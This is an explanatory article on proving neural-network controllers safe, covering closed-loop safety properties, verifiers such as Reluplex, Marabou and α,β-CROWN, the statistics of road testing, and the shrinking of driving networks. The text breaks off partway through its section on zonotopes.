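# Formal Verification and Size Reduction of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Control

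## What is a neural controller, and what would it mean to prove it safe?

A neural controller, or controller network, is a neural network used to control a machine. Its output might be a steering angle for a car, a climb advisory for a pilot, or a torque for a motor. Engineers don't write its rules by hand but train it, on examples or by trial and error in simulation. The result is a long list of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically instead of running them and looking at the results. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both subjects to Alan Turing, who described trainable networks of simple units in 1948 and proved a small factorial program correct in 1949. The two fields then had almost no contact for decades.

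Turing could prove a factorial program fully correct because mathematics already defines the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating a sentence, and Albarghouthi concludes that proofs about networks must be limited to particular properties, such as never reaching a bad state. Controllers are a comparatively easy case because a property such as two cars colliding can be written as an inequality on their positions.

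### The network as a formula

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers, always in the same direction. If zᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers that enters layer i, the layer computes

zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(s) = max(0, s).

The matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, which set how strongly each incoming number affects each outgoing one. The vector bᵢ holds the biases, which are constants added to the weighted sums. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry of zᵢ is one neuron. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the output can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

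A car that keeps its distance from the car ahead gives a network small enough to work out by hand. Let the inputs be the gap d in metres and the closing speed c in metres per second, and let the network have a single hidden neuron:

h = ReLU(20 + 2c − d), command = −0.5 h (in m/s²; negative means braking).

With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the sum inside the ReLU is −10, so h is zero and the car coasts. With a gap of 30 metres at the same closing speed, the sum is +10 and the command is to brake at 5 m/s². The line d = 20 + 2c divides the input plane into two regions. The command is zero where d is greater than 20 + 2c, and it is the linear expression −10 − c + 0.5d where d is smaller.

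Larger networks have the same structure with more cuts. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Fixing which neurons do which reduces the whole network to multiplying the input by one matrix and adding one constant vector. The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines a piecewise linear network as one whose input set divides into polyhedra, with the network linear on each.

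On any single piece, most questions about the network are school algebra with many variables, but a network with N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ pieces, one for each pattern of neurons being on or off. For a hundred neurons, that is about 10³⁰. Far fewer patterns occur in practice, because many neurons stay on or stay off across all the inputs of interest, but the worst case still grows exponentially with N.

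### The network in a loop

A controller acts on something. Control engineers call it the plant, which here means both cars and the road, as equations of motion describe them. The state is the list of numbers that fixes what the plant will do next, given the commands: positions, speeds and accelerations. At regular intervals the network reads the state and issues a command, which holds until the next reading. That interval is the control period. If f stands for the plant's motion over one period and π for the network, then

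xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)),

which is how Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the closed loop in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers. The network's output at one step changes its own input at the next. A slightly late command leaves a slightly smaller gap, the network answers that smaller gap, and the error may die out or grow.

A yearly comparison of verification tools, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), uses a more realistic version of the car example as a standard test problem. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the driver's set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it returns an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The plant's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of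 each car, and the real acceleration lags the command by about half a second.

A safety proof also needs a definition of what must not happen. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) specifies a problem by a set of starting states, a time step, a number of steps and a set of unsafe states for each step. The loop is safe in this sense if, at every step, no trajectory from the starting states is in that step's unsafe set. The paper also requires every trajectory to reach a goal set at some point. This rules out controllers that are safe but useless, such as one that avoids hitting anything ahead by never moving the car.

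### Three kinds of claim

The weakest kind of claim, called an open-loop property, concerns the network alone. It holds if every input in a given set produces an output in another given set. For the car, one such property is that the network commands braking whenever the gap is small and closing. Suppose "small and closing" means any gap d up to 20 metres and any closing speed c from 1 to 15 m/s. For the one-neuron network above, the sum 20 + 2c − d is smallest at d = 20 and c = 1, where it equals 2, so the network always brakes at 1 m/s² or more on this set. This calculation is a complete proof of the property for the infinitely many inputs in the set.

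It does not show that the car is safe. It leaves out the plant, so it cannot establish whether braking at that rate is enough, or whether the car should have begun to brake much earlier. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, make the general point that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a controlled system, because it leaves out the physics. Researchers run separate competitions for verifying networks by themselves and for verifying closed loops. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the second.

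A time-bounded closed-loop property covers the controller and the plant together, up to a fixed time. In the test problem of Sasaki and colleagues, the car ahead is suddenly commanded to slow down at 2 m/s², and the aim is to show that no collision can follow within 5 seconds. The formal requirement is stricter: the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. This must hold for a small set of starting states, with a gap between 79 and 100 metres, the follower's speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s, and the leader's between 32 and 32.2 m/s. All four participating tools proved the property, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

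A cruise controller should be safe however long the trip, not just for 5 seconds, so we need to prove the unbounded property that the car never collides. Following the motion step by step cannot prove this, since there is no last step. The usual approach is to find a set of safe states that the car cannot leave. Let B be the hardest braking the car can manage. Braking at B, it stops closing after c/B seconds and uses up c²/(2B) metres of the gap. As long as the gap is greater than zero and no smaller than that braking distance, a crash is still avoidable. Suppose that from every such state the network's command, held for one control period, causes no collision and leaves the car in such a state again. Then a car that starts in the set is still in it after one period, hence after two, and so on for as long as it drives. A set with this property is called an invariant, and Teuber and colleagues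 use this one in their proof for a car-following network. The physics is needed only to show which commands keep the car inside the set. The remaining step is to check that the network issues only those commands, which is again an open-loop property, but a much better chosen one than "brake when close".

The one-neuron network fails this test. Suppose the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², commands take effect at once, and the car ahead holds its speed. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, as when a fast car approaches a stationary one, the braking distance is 100 metres. With a gap of 101 metres, the car can still avoid a collision, but 20 + 80 − 101 is −1, so the neuron is off and the network commands no braking. A tenth of a second later the gap is 97 metres and no command can prevent the crash. The open-loop property from above still holds for this network. The claim "no collision within one second"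 also holds, even though the car is certain to crash later, because it covers at most 40 of the 101 metres in that second.

### What a proof adds to testing, and what it leaves open

Each test tries one input or trajectory, so any number of tests leaves infinitely many states untried. A proof covers every state in a specified set, however unlikely. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship in wind and found that it performed very well on average. They discovered only through verification that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where it could not cope with certain improbable gusts. One of their car-following networks gave unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, adding runs that started from the states where it had failed, and could then prove it safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, on a scale that went up to 100. For those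 gaps they propose a separate emergency brake.

The guarantee, however, covers only the equations and the property that somebody wrote down. In the unbounded proof of Teuber and colleagues, the car ahead drives at constant speed forever. In the 5-second problem, it brakes moderately, with a generous gap between the cars. Neither result covers a leader that brakes hard after ten minutes on the motorway. Even a modelling choice that seems minor can reverse the result. One of the four tools that Sasaki and colleagues compared, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per control period. On a problem about balancing a pendulum, the other three tools proved the controller correct, while immrax found a violation because it was analysing a different loop.

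A counterexample is a state or input that violates the property, such as the 101-metre gap. Verification amounts to an exhaustive search for counterexamples. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines it as determining whether the given set contains an input for which all the layer equations hold and the safety condition fails. If there is no such input, the property holds. A single counterexample refutes it, and engineers can also use that counterexample to retrain the network.

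A verifier, the tool that carries out this search, is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Safety depends on soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown", which reflects a limit of the tool and leaves open whether the controller has the property. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, one tool answered "unknown" on a double-pendulum problem where two others found a proof. No tool could settle another problem, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, even though simulations looked fine.

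Such verdicts arise because most fast methods compute with sets somewhat larger than the true ones. The methods are sound because the larger sets contain everything in the true sets, but an enlarged set may touch the unsafe region when the true set does not. Akinwande and colleagues describe the common remedy for networks by themselves, which is to split the problem into smaller cases and compute again until every case yields a proof or one yields a counterexample. This can be slow because deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known complete method can take exponential time on bad instances.

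Counterexamples also need checking, because a computer simulates motion with rounded numbers and finite time steps, and a simulated crash may be an artefact of these approximations. The developers of CORA, one of the four tools, therefore use random simulations only to find suspicious runs, then recompute those runs with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a violation.

### Size reduction and the safety case

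Size reduction means replacing a network with one that behaves nearly the same but takes less storage and computation. This can be done by removing parts of the network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, or training a small network to imitate a large one. It also saves energy and shortens the delay between reading the state and issuing the command. The delay directly affects safety, since at a closing speed of 10 m/s the gap shrinks by a metre every tenth of a second. The car-following network with five layers of 20 neurons has little need for reduction because its roughly 1,800 weights and biases take up about 7 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits each. Networks that read camera images can have many millions of weights. A reduced network is a different function from the original, so a proof about one does not automatically hold for the other. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control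 Systems* (2023) uses a smaller network in place of the original to verify a car-following loop, and the method depends on a guaranteed limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the car, the top-level claim might be that the cruise controller is acceptably safe on dry motorways in daylight. It would rest on further claims that the radar measures the gap accurately enough, that the brakes deliver the deceleration B assumed in the equations, that the network in the car's memory is the one the engineers verified, and that the car detects when rain starts. A proof that the loop never reaches a collision can strongly support one branch of this argument, but the others need tests, measurements and inspections. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*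 (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, lists combining such different kinds of evidence among the field's open problems. One difficulty it raises is how to be sure that two techniques, applied to two parts of a system, have verified the same property.

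## Why did driving and flight networks create a demand for proofs and for smaller networks?

Neural networks have steered road vehicles since the late 1980s. ALVINN, an early three-layer network, took images from a camera and a laser range finder and returned the direction in which the vehicle should travel. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained it on simulated road images and tested it on real roads at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, cut the training time to under five minutes by using a human driver's responses as examples. The network then drove a modified Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour on paved and unpaved roads.

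*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that papers on verification have cited as a motive ever since. DAVE-2, which NVIDIA later called PilotNet, turns the picture from one front-facing camera into a steering command 30 times a second. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so driving straight ahead is 0 and left and right turns have opposite signs.

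DAVE-2 has nine layers. The first rescales the image. The next five are convolutional. Each slides the same small grids of weights across the whole image, so it needs far fewer weights than a layer that connects every pixel to every neuron. The last three are fully connected, like the layers of the car-following networks. The network has about 27 million connections but only 250,000 parameters (weights and biases).

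The training data came from about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow. The team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. Such recordings contain almost no examples of a car leaving its lane, so a car steered by a network trained on them alone would slowly drift off the road. The team therefore recorded off-centre views with two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, and made more by shifting and rotating the images. They paired each of these views with the steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds.

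On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving. At that rate, 98% corresponds to one intervention every five minutes. They end their paper by calling for work on the network's robustness and on methods to verify it.

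### Learned control at the end of 2026

DAVE-2 was a research prototype that controlled only steering. Networks now control both speed and steering in cars on sale. A driving system is end-to-end if learned networks map sensor data to a planned path or to control commands, with little hand-written logic in between. The older, modular design uses separate components to detect objects, predict their motion, plan a path and follow it.

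In 2024, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network, first for city streets and then, at the end of September, for motorways (Fortune, 2025). It began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software in the United States in November 2026. The network has grown from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion, according to the Chinese motoring news agency 网通社 in *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), and Tesla's robotaxis run the same software. The British company Wayve (2026) also describes its technology as end-to-end. It opened supervised rides in London with Uber on 3 September 2026, and later that month Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's system into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*). In China, XPeng and Li Auto brought end-to-end systems to customers' cars in 2024.

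Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has a mixed design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts are trained together, so training uses errors in the planned path to correct the parts that process sensor data as well. As in a pure end-to-end system, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, but the model also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. A separate validation layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. That layer also relies on learned components, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it "AI-based".

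In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking that approach, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also serve its commercial interests. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that both companies now train their networks end to end. For a verifier, the designs differ in whether they produce anything explicit to check between the camera input and the driving commands.

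NVIDIA supplies models and computers to carmakers. Its Alpamayo models take video from several cameras and return a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation of the manoeuvre. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the models have between 10 and 34 billion parameters.

Learned control has spread beyond cars. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported on a network that operated all 19 magnetic control coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, and held the hot plasma in chosen shapes. From December 2022 the US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force flew learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 they flew one against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. In civil aviation the need to save memory came first, and engineers trained networks to replace a collision-avoidance table that was too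 large for aircraft computers.

### What a learned controller gives up

In a hand-written cruise controller, a requirement such as "brake when the gap is shorter than the braking distance" corresponds to particular lines of code. A reviewer can find and check those lines, and after a change can retest whatever depends on them. In a neural network, nobody can identify the weights that implement "stay in the lane", and retraining may change all the weights. Bojarski and colleagues designed DAVE-2's convolutional layers to extract features of the road and its last three layers to act as the controller, but they note that training the whole network together makes it impossible to say where one function ends and the other begins.

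A network also returns an output for every input, sensible or not. When the DAVE-2 team fed the network a picture of a forest with no road, the first layers produced mostly noise, but the last layer still computes a steering command from that noise. A programmer who thinks of missing lane markings can add an explicit check for them, but the dangerous cases for a learned controller may be ones that nobody has thought of, such as the improbable gusts that the airship controller of Teuber and colleagues could not handle.

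Large inputs make this worse, because many tiny changes can add up. DAVE-2's input is an image of 66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, or 39,600 numbers. Consider a neuron that takes in all of them, with every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, change each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image and too small for a human to notice. If the directions of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's sum typically moves by about 0.008. If each change has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the sum moves by

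39,600 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.55,

which is about 200 times as much. A convolutional neuron covers only a small patch of the image, but the effect can build up from layer to layer. Tests with random noise will almost never hit the aligned pattern, so engineers have to search for it deliberately or prove that no such pattern alters the command by more than a tolerable amount.

### How many miles would be enough?

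Developers could instead let the cars drive and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US policy institute RAND calculated how much driving that would take.

Let r be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − r)ⁿ. After a clean record of n miles, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r if a car with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record. The smallest n that suffices satisfies

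(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. American traffic crashes caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

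A test of 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during it. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even with no deaths, 275 million miles shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. The last column of these results from Kalra and Paddock gives the far greater distances needed to show that it is better, assuming that the car really is 20% safer and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting this.

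| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a lower rate if the car is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures depend on the event counted and the country. Driverless Future counts fatal crashes rather than deaths and gets 291 million miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculates that a comparable test for fatal crashes needs only millions of miles in the United States or China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

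The table also shows that milder events need far fewer miles, which is the main objection to the argument. Soon after the RAND study appeared, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, 2016). He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer drives. Thomas (2016), in the same discussion, replied that this holds only if the test cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. The proposal also assumes that crashes are as likely to be fatal with a computer driving as with a human. A learned driver that almost never has minor crashes but on rare occasions fails to brake for a lorry at full speed would pass a test that counts crashes,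 even if its fatality rate were too high.

Interventions by a supervising driver are milder still and even quicker to count. Tesla says version 15 improved its rate of critical interventions 25-fold, though Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that the company gave no baseline. The news site Electrek estimates that the improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. Driving 150,000 miles without a critical intervention would be enough to support a rate that low. But the rate depends partly on how cautious the supervising driver is, and there is no fixed formula for estimating deaths from interventions.

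The 3/r rule also applies to published driving records. 网通社 reported that Tesla's head of AI said in mid-2026 that robotaxis with an early version 15 had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a major accident. Three divided by 380,000 is about 790 per 100 million miles, so with 95% confidence this record rules out only major-accident rates above that. This limit is four times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers.

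Simulated miles cost less than road miles. Waymo analyses tens of billions of them, and can repeat a rare event, such as a car cutting across three lanes, as often as it needs to. The company found that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react to what the simulated car does, so a useful simulator must also model their reactions. Simulated miles therefore count as evidence only to the extent that the modelled drivers, sensors and weather behave like real ones, and checking this requires evidence from the road.

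Fleets have also grown beyond what was assumed in 2016. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026 and adds millions every week, so driving 275 million miles is now feasible. But those miles still come too late to help decide whether a car may go on the road in the first place.

The problem is harder than Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest, because their calculation assumes one fixed system and each software update produces a different network. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new network every three months. Each version then accumulates 52 million miles. Even if it drives them all without a death, developers can conclude only that its death rate is below 5.8 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. They can argue that some of the old version's record should count for the new one because the two are similar, but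 that is hard to defend when the new network is ten times as large.

A proof about the old network also doesn't apply to the updated one, but a computer can redo it. For a network as small as the car-following one, this takes seconds, so engineers could repeat the proof for every new version before installing it in a car.

### Why the network has to be small

End-to-end driving systems grew larger, although Bojarski and colleagues had expected them to be smaller because the network would learn to do the task in as few steps as possible. DAVE-2's 250,000 parameters take up 1 megabyte at 32 bits each, while ten billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes even at 8 bits each. If the processor reads every weight once per image and images arrive 30 times a second, the memory has to deliver 300 gigabytes per second for the weights alone.

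Tesla's current onboard computer, AI4, can perform an estimated 300 to 500 trillion operations per second, according to 网通社. Several tasks share that capacity, including drawing the live animated view of the road that version 15 shows on screen.

The largest driving models do not fit in cars. NVIDIA tested the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super on an H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model used about 76 gigabytes (72,115 MiB) with seven cameras. The weights alone, at 16 bits each, take up about nine-tenths of that. NVIDIA therefore offers the Alpamayo models as teachers that stay in the cloud. Carmakers can train a compact student network to imitate the teacher, a technique called distillation, and run the student on NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. Waymo also distils its models, because its teachers are too big to make decisions in real time on the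 vehicle.

Power and heat also limit the onboard computer. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts. An electric car that averages 25 km/h in town and uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 km draws 3.75 kilowatts on average, so one H100 at full load would add nearly a fifth to its consumption. All of that power becomes heat, which the car must remove even in hot weather.

Computation also takes time. NVIDIA reports that the first Alpamayo model took 99 milliseconds to respond in road tests in city traffic. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels 3.6 metres in 100 milliseconds. That adds little to the 81 metres it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². But a car that would have stopped just short of a stationary lorry without the delay would instead hit it at √(2 × 8 × 3.6) ≈ 7.6 m/s, or 27 km/h.

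Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle or a police officer's hand signals. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control, so a faster network handles the immediate driving and the slow one only contributes hints. The tokamak controller had far less time than a driving network, since it had to issue a command every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. The researchers kept the network that ran on the machine small and used a larger one only during training.

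## How is a property of a network by itself proved?

The methods for proving an open-loop property differ mainly in how much detail of the network they keep, and a network with two neurons is large enough to compare them:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ be the sums inside the two ReLUs. The true maximum of y is 2, reached for example at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

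### Bounds and case splits

Interval arithmetic is the method that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in turn. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is sound, but it exceeds 2.5, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too high because z₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1, while z₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both sums depending on the same x₂.

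A linear relaxation does keep it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Using this for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x₂ cancels and the bound drops to 3, which is still too high. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the line equals 1 and the ReLU equals 0.

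Splitting into cases removes that gap, because a neuron that is known to be on or off is exactly linear:

- Both neurons on: y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- Only the first on: y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- Only the second on: y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.
- Both off: y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and the property holds. In a network with N neurons, branch and bound avoids most of the 2ᴺ possible cases by computing a bound first and splitting only where the bound is too weak. In the example, the first split is on the first neuron. If it is off, then y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2 and this case needs no further split. If it is on, the relaxation of the second neuron still allows y to reach 3, so this case must be split again. The proof therefore takes three cases instead of four. In a larger network, settling a case by its bounds while 20 neurons are still undecided avoids checking up to about a million smaller cases.

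A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into strips of width w, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w within each strip, so four strips of width 0.5 are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 without any relaxation. No number of strips would prove the tighter property y ≤ 2, which splitting on the neurons proves at once. Input splitting works best for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of DAVE-2's 39,600 inputs would make 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰.

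### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that instead searches for a counterexample. In the example, a counterexample has to satisfy the limits on x₁ and x₂, the equations for z₁ and z₂, the equation y = h₁ + h₂, the violation y > 2.5, and the two conditions h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). All of these constraints are linear except the last two.

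The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, starts from arbitrary values. It repeatedly changes a variable that is outside its limits and recalculates the variables that depend on it. It stops when all variables are within their limits or when no change can help. Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs by letting h differ from ReLU(z) temporarily and correcting the difference later.

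Suppose we ask whether y can be 1.5 or more. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the algorithm might set it to 1.5, which requires h₁ = 1.5. Now h₁ doesn't match z₁ = 0, so the algorithm raises z₁ to 1.5. That requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, for example x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Then z₂ is 0.5, so h₂ must be 0.5 too, and y rises to 2. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found a suitable input without splitting on any neuron.

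The original property has no counterexample, and tighter bounds show this quickly. Since h₂ is at most 2, y can exceed 2.5 only if h₁ exceeds 0.5, which requires the first neuron to be on. By the same argument, the second neuron must also be on. But then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. Here, assuming that the property is violated determines the state of both neurons, which a calculation running only from input to output cannot do.

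Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier split responsible and can undo several splits at once. Katz and colleagues compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about aircraft advisory networks with 300 neurons each. Two of the solvers solved none within four hours, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

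Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. The version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) adds up how far the current values violate all the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce that total to zero, rather than repairing the violations one by one. If it needs to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest effect on the total. After every split it recomputes bounds for the whole network, so it combines the search for a counterexample with bound propagation.

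Marabou can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. The proof is a tree of cases, and each final case comes with multipliers that combine its linear constraints into a contradiction. In the case with both neurons on, multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition but did not enter in 2026.

### Mixed-integer programming

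A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industry uses such programs for scheduling and logistics, so fast solvers already exist. To encode a neuron, let its sum z lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and let h be its output. Following Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, but with 1 standing for "on", the constraints are

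z = h − s,  0 ≤ h ≤ u·a,  0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

If a = 1, then s must be 0 and h equals z, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, then h must be 0 and the neuron is off. A neuron is called stable if its sum cannot change sign on the input set. A stable neuron does not need the variable a, because its output is always z or always 0. The program therefore has one binary variable for each unstable neuron.

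In the example, the solver maximises h₁ + h₂ with l = −2 and u = 2. It first lets a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives h + s ≤ 2, and since s = h − z, h ≤ (z + 2)/2. This is the same line as in the linear relaxation, so the solver's first bound is again 3. The solver then uses branch and bound to fix a₁ and a₂ to whole numbers and finds a maximum of 2.

The tightness of l and u matters a great deal. If we knew only that the sums lie between −10 and 10, the constraints would still be correct, but the first bound would be 11 instead of 3. In a deep network with loose bounds, a solver may have to try a huge number of combinations. Katz and colleagues found that Gurobi was quick whenever it needed no case splits and ran out of time whenever it did. Current tools compute tight bounds first. One mode of Marabou does this and then passes the whole problem to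 Gurobi, because each solver does well on problems where the other does poorly.

### CROWN, with optimised slopes and multipliers

CROWN applies the linear relaxation to networks with many layers. For each unstable neuron it uses a line above the ReLU and a line below it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer. CROWN repeats this step until only the inputs remain, and the maximum of a linear expression over a box is easy to compute. The limits l and u for each neuron come from the same calculation, applied to the layers before it. All this is matrix multiplication,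 which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast.

The slope α plays no part in the bound y ≤ 3, which uses only upper lines. But suppose the property is y ≥ x₁. With the same slope for both neurons, the lower lines give

y − x₁ ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1, which is too low to prove the property. With α = ½, it is always 0, which proves the property. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting all of them slightly to improve the bound. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point.

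Case splits need one more ingredient. Suppose the property is y ≥ −0.5, and consider the case with both neurons on. There y = 2x₁, whose minimum over the whole input box is −2. That looks like a violation, but at x₁ = −1 the neurons can't both be on. The bound has to take account of the conditions z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 that define the case. β-CROWN does this with multipliers. For any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative, every input in this case satisfies

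y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂),

because the subtracted terms are not negative. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is exactly 0, which settles the case. (Interval arithmetic would have proved this particular property without any split, but the multipliers work in the same way in networks where it fails.) Like the slopes, the multipliers can be improved by gradient steps. A GPU can therefore work on many cases together, with no need for a separate linear-programming solver in each one.

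The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines these bounds with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem and the tight bounds it has computed to a mixed-integer solver.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Another group of methods follows the whole set of possible values through the network. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are already such numbers. The pairs (z₁, z₂) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which a zonotope represents exactly. Interval arithmetic would use the square around it, with twice the area.

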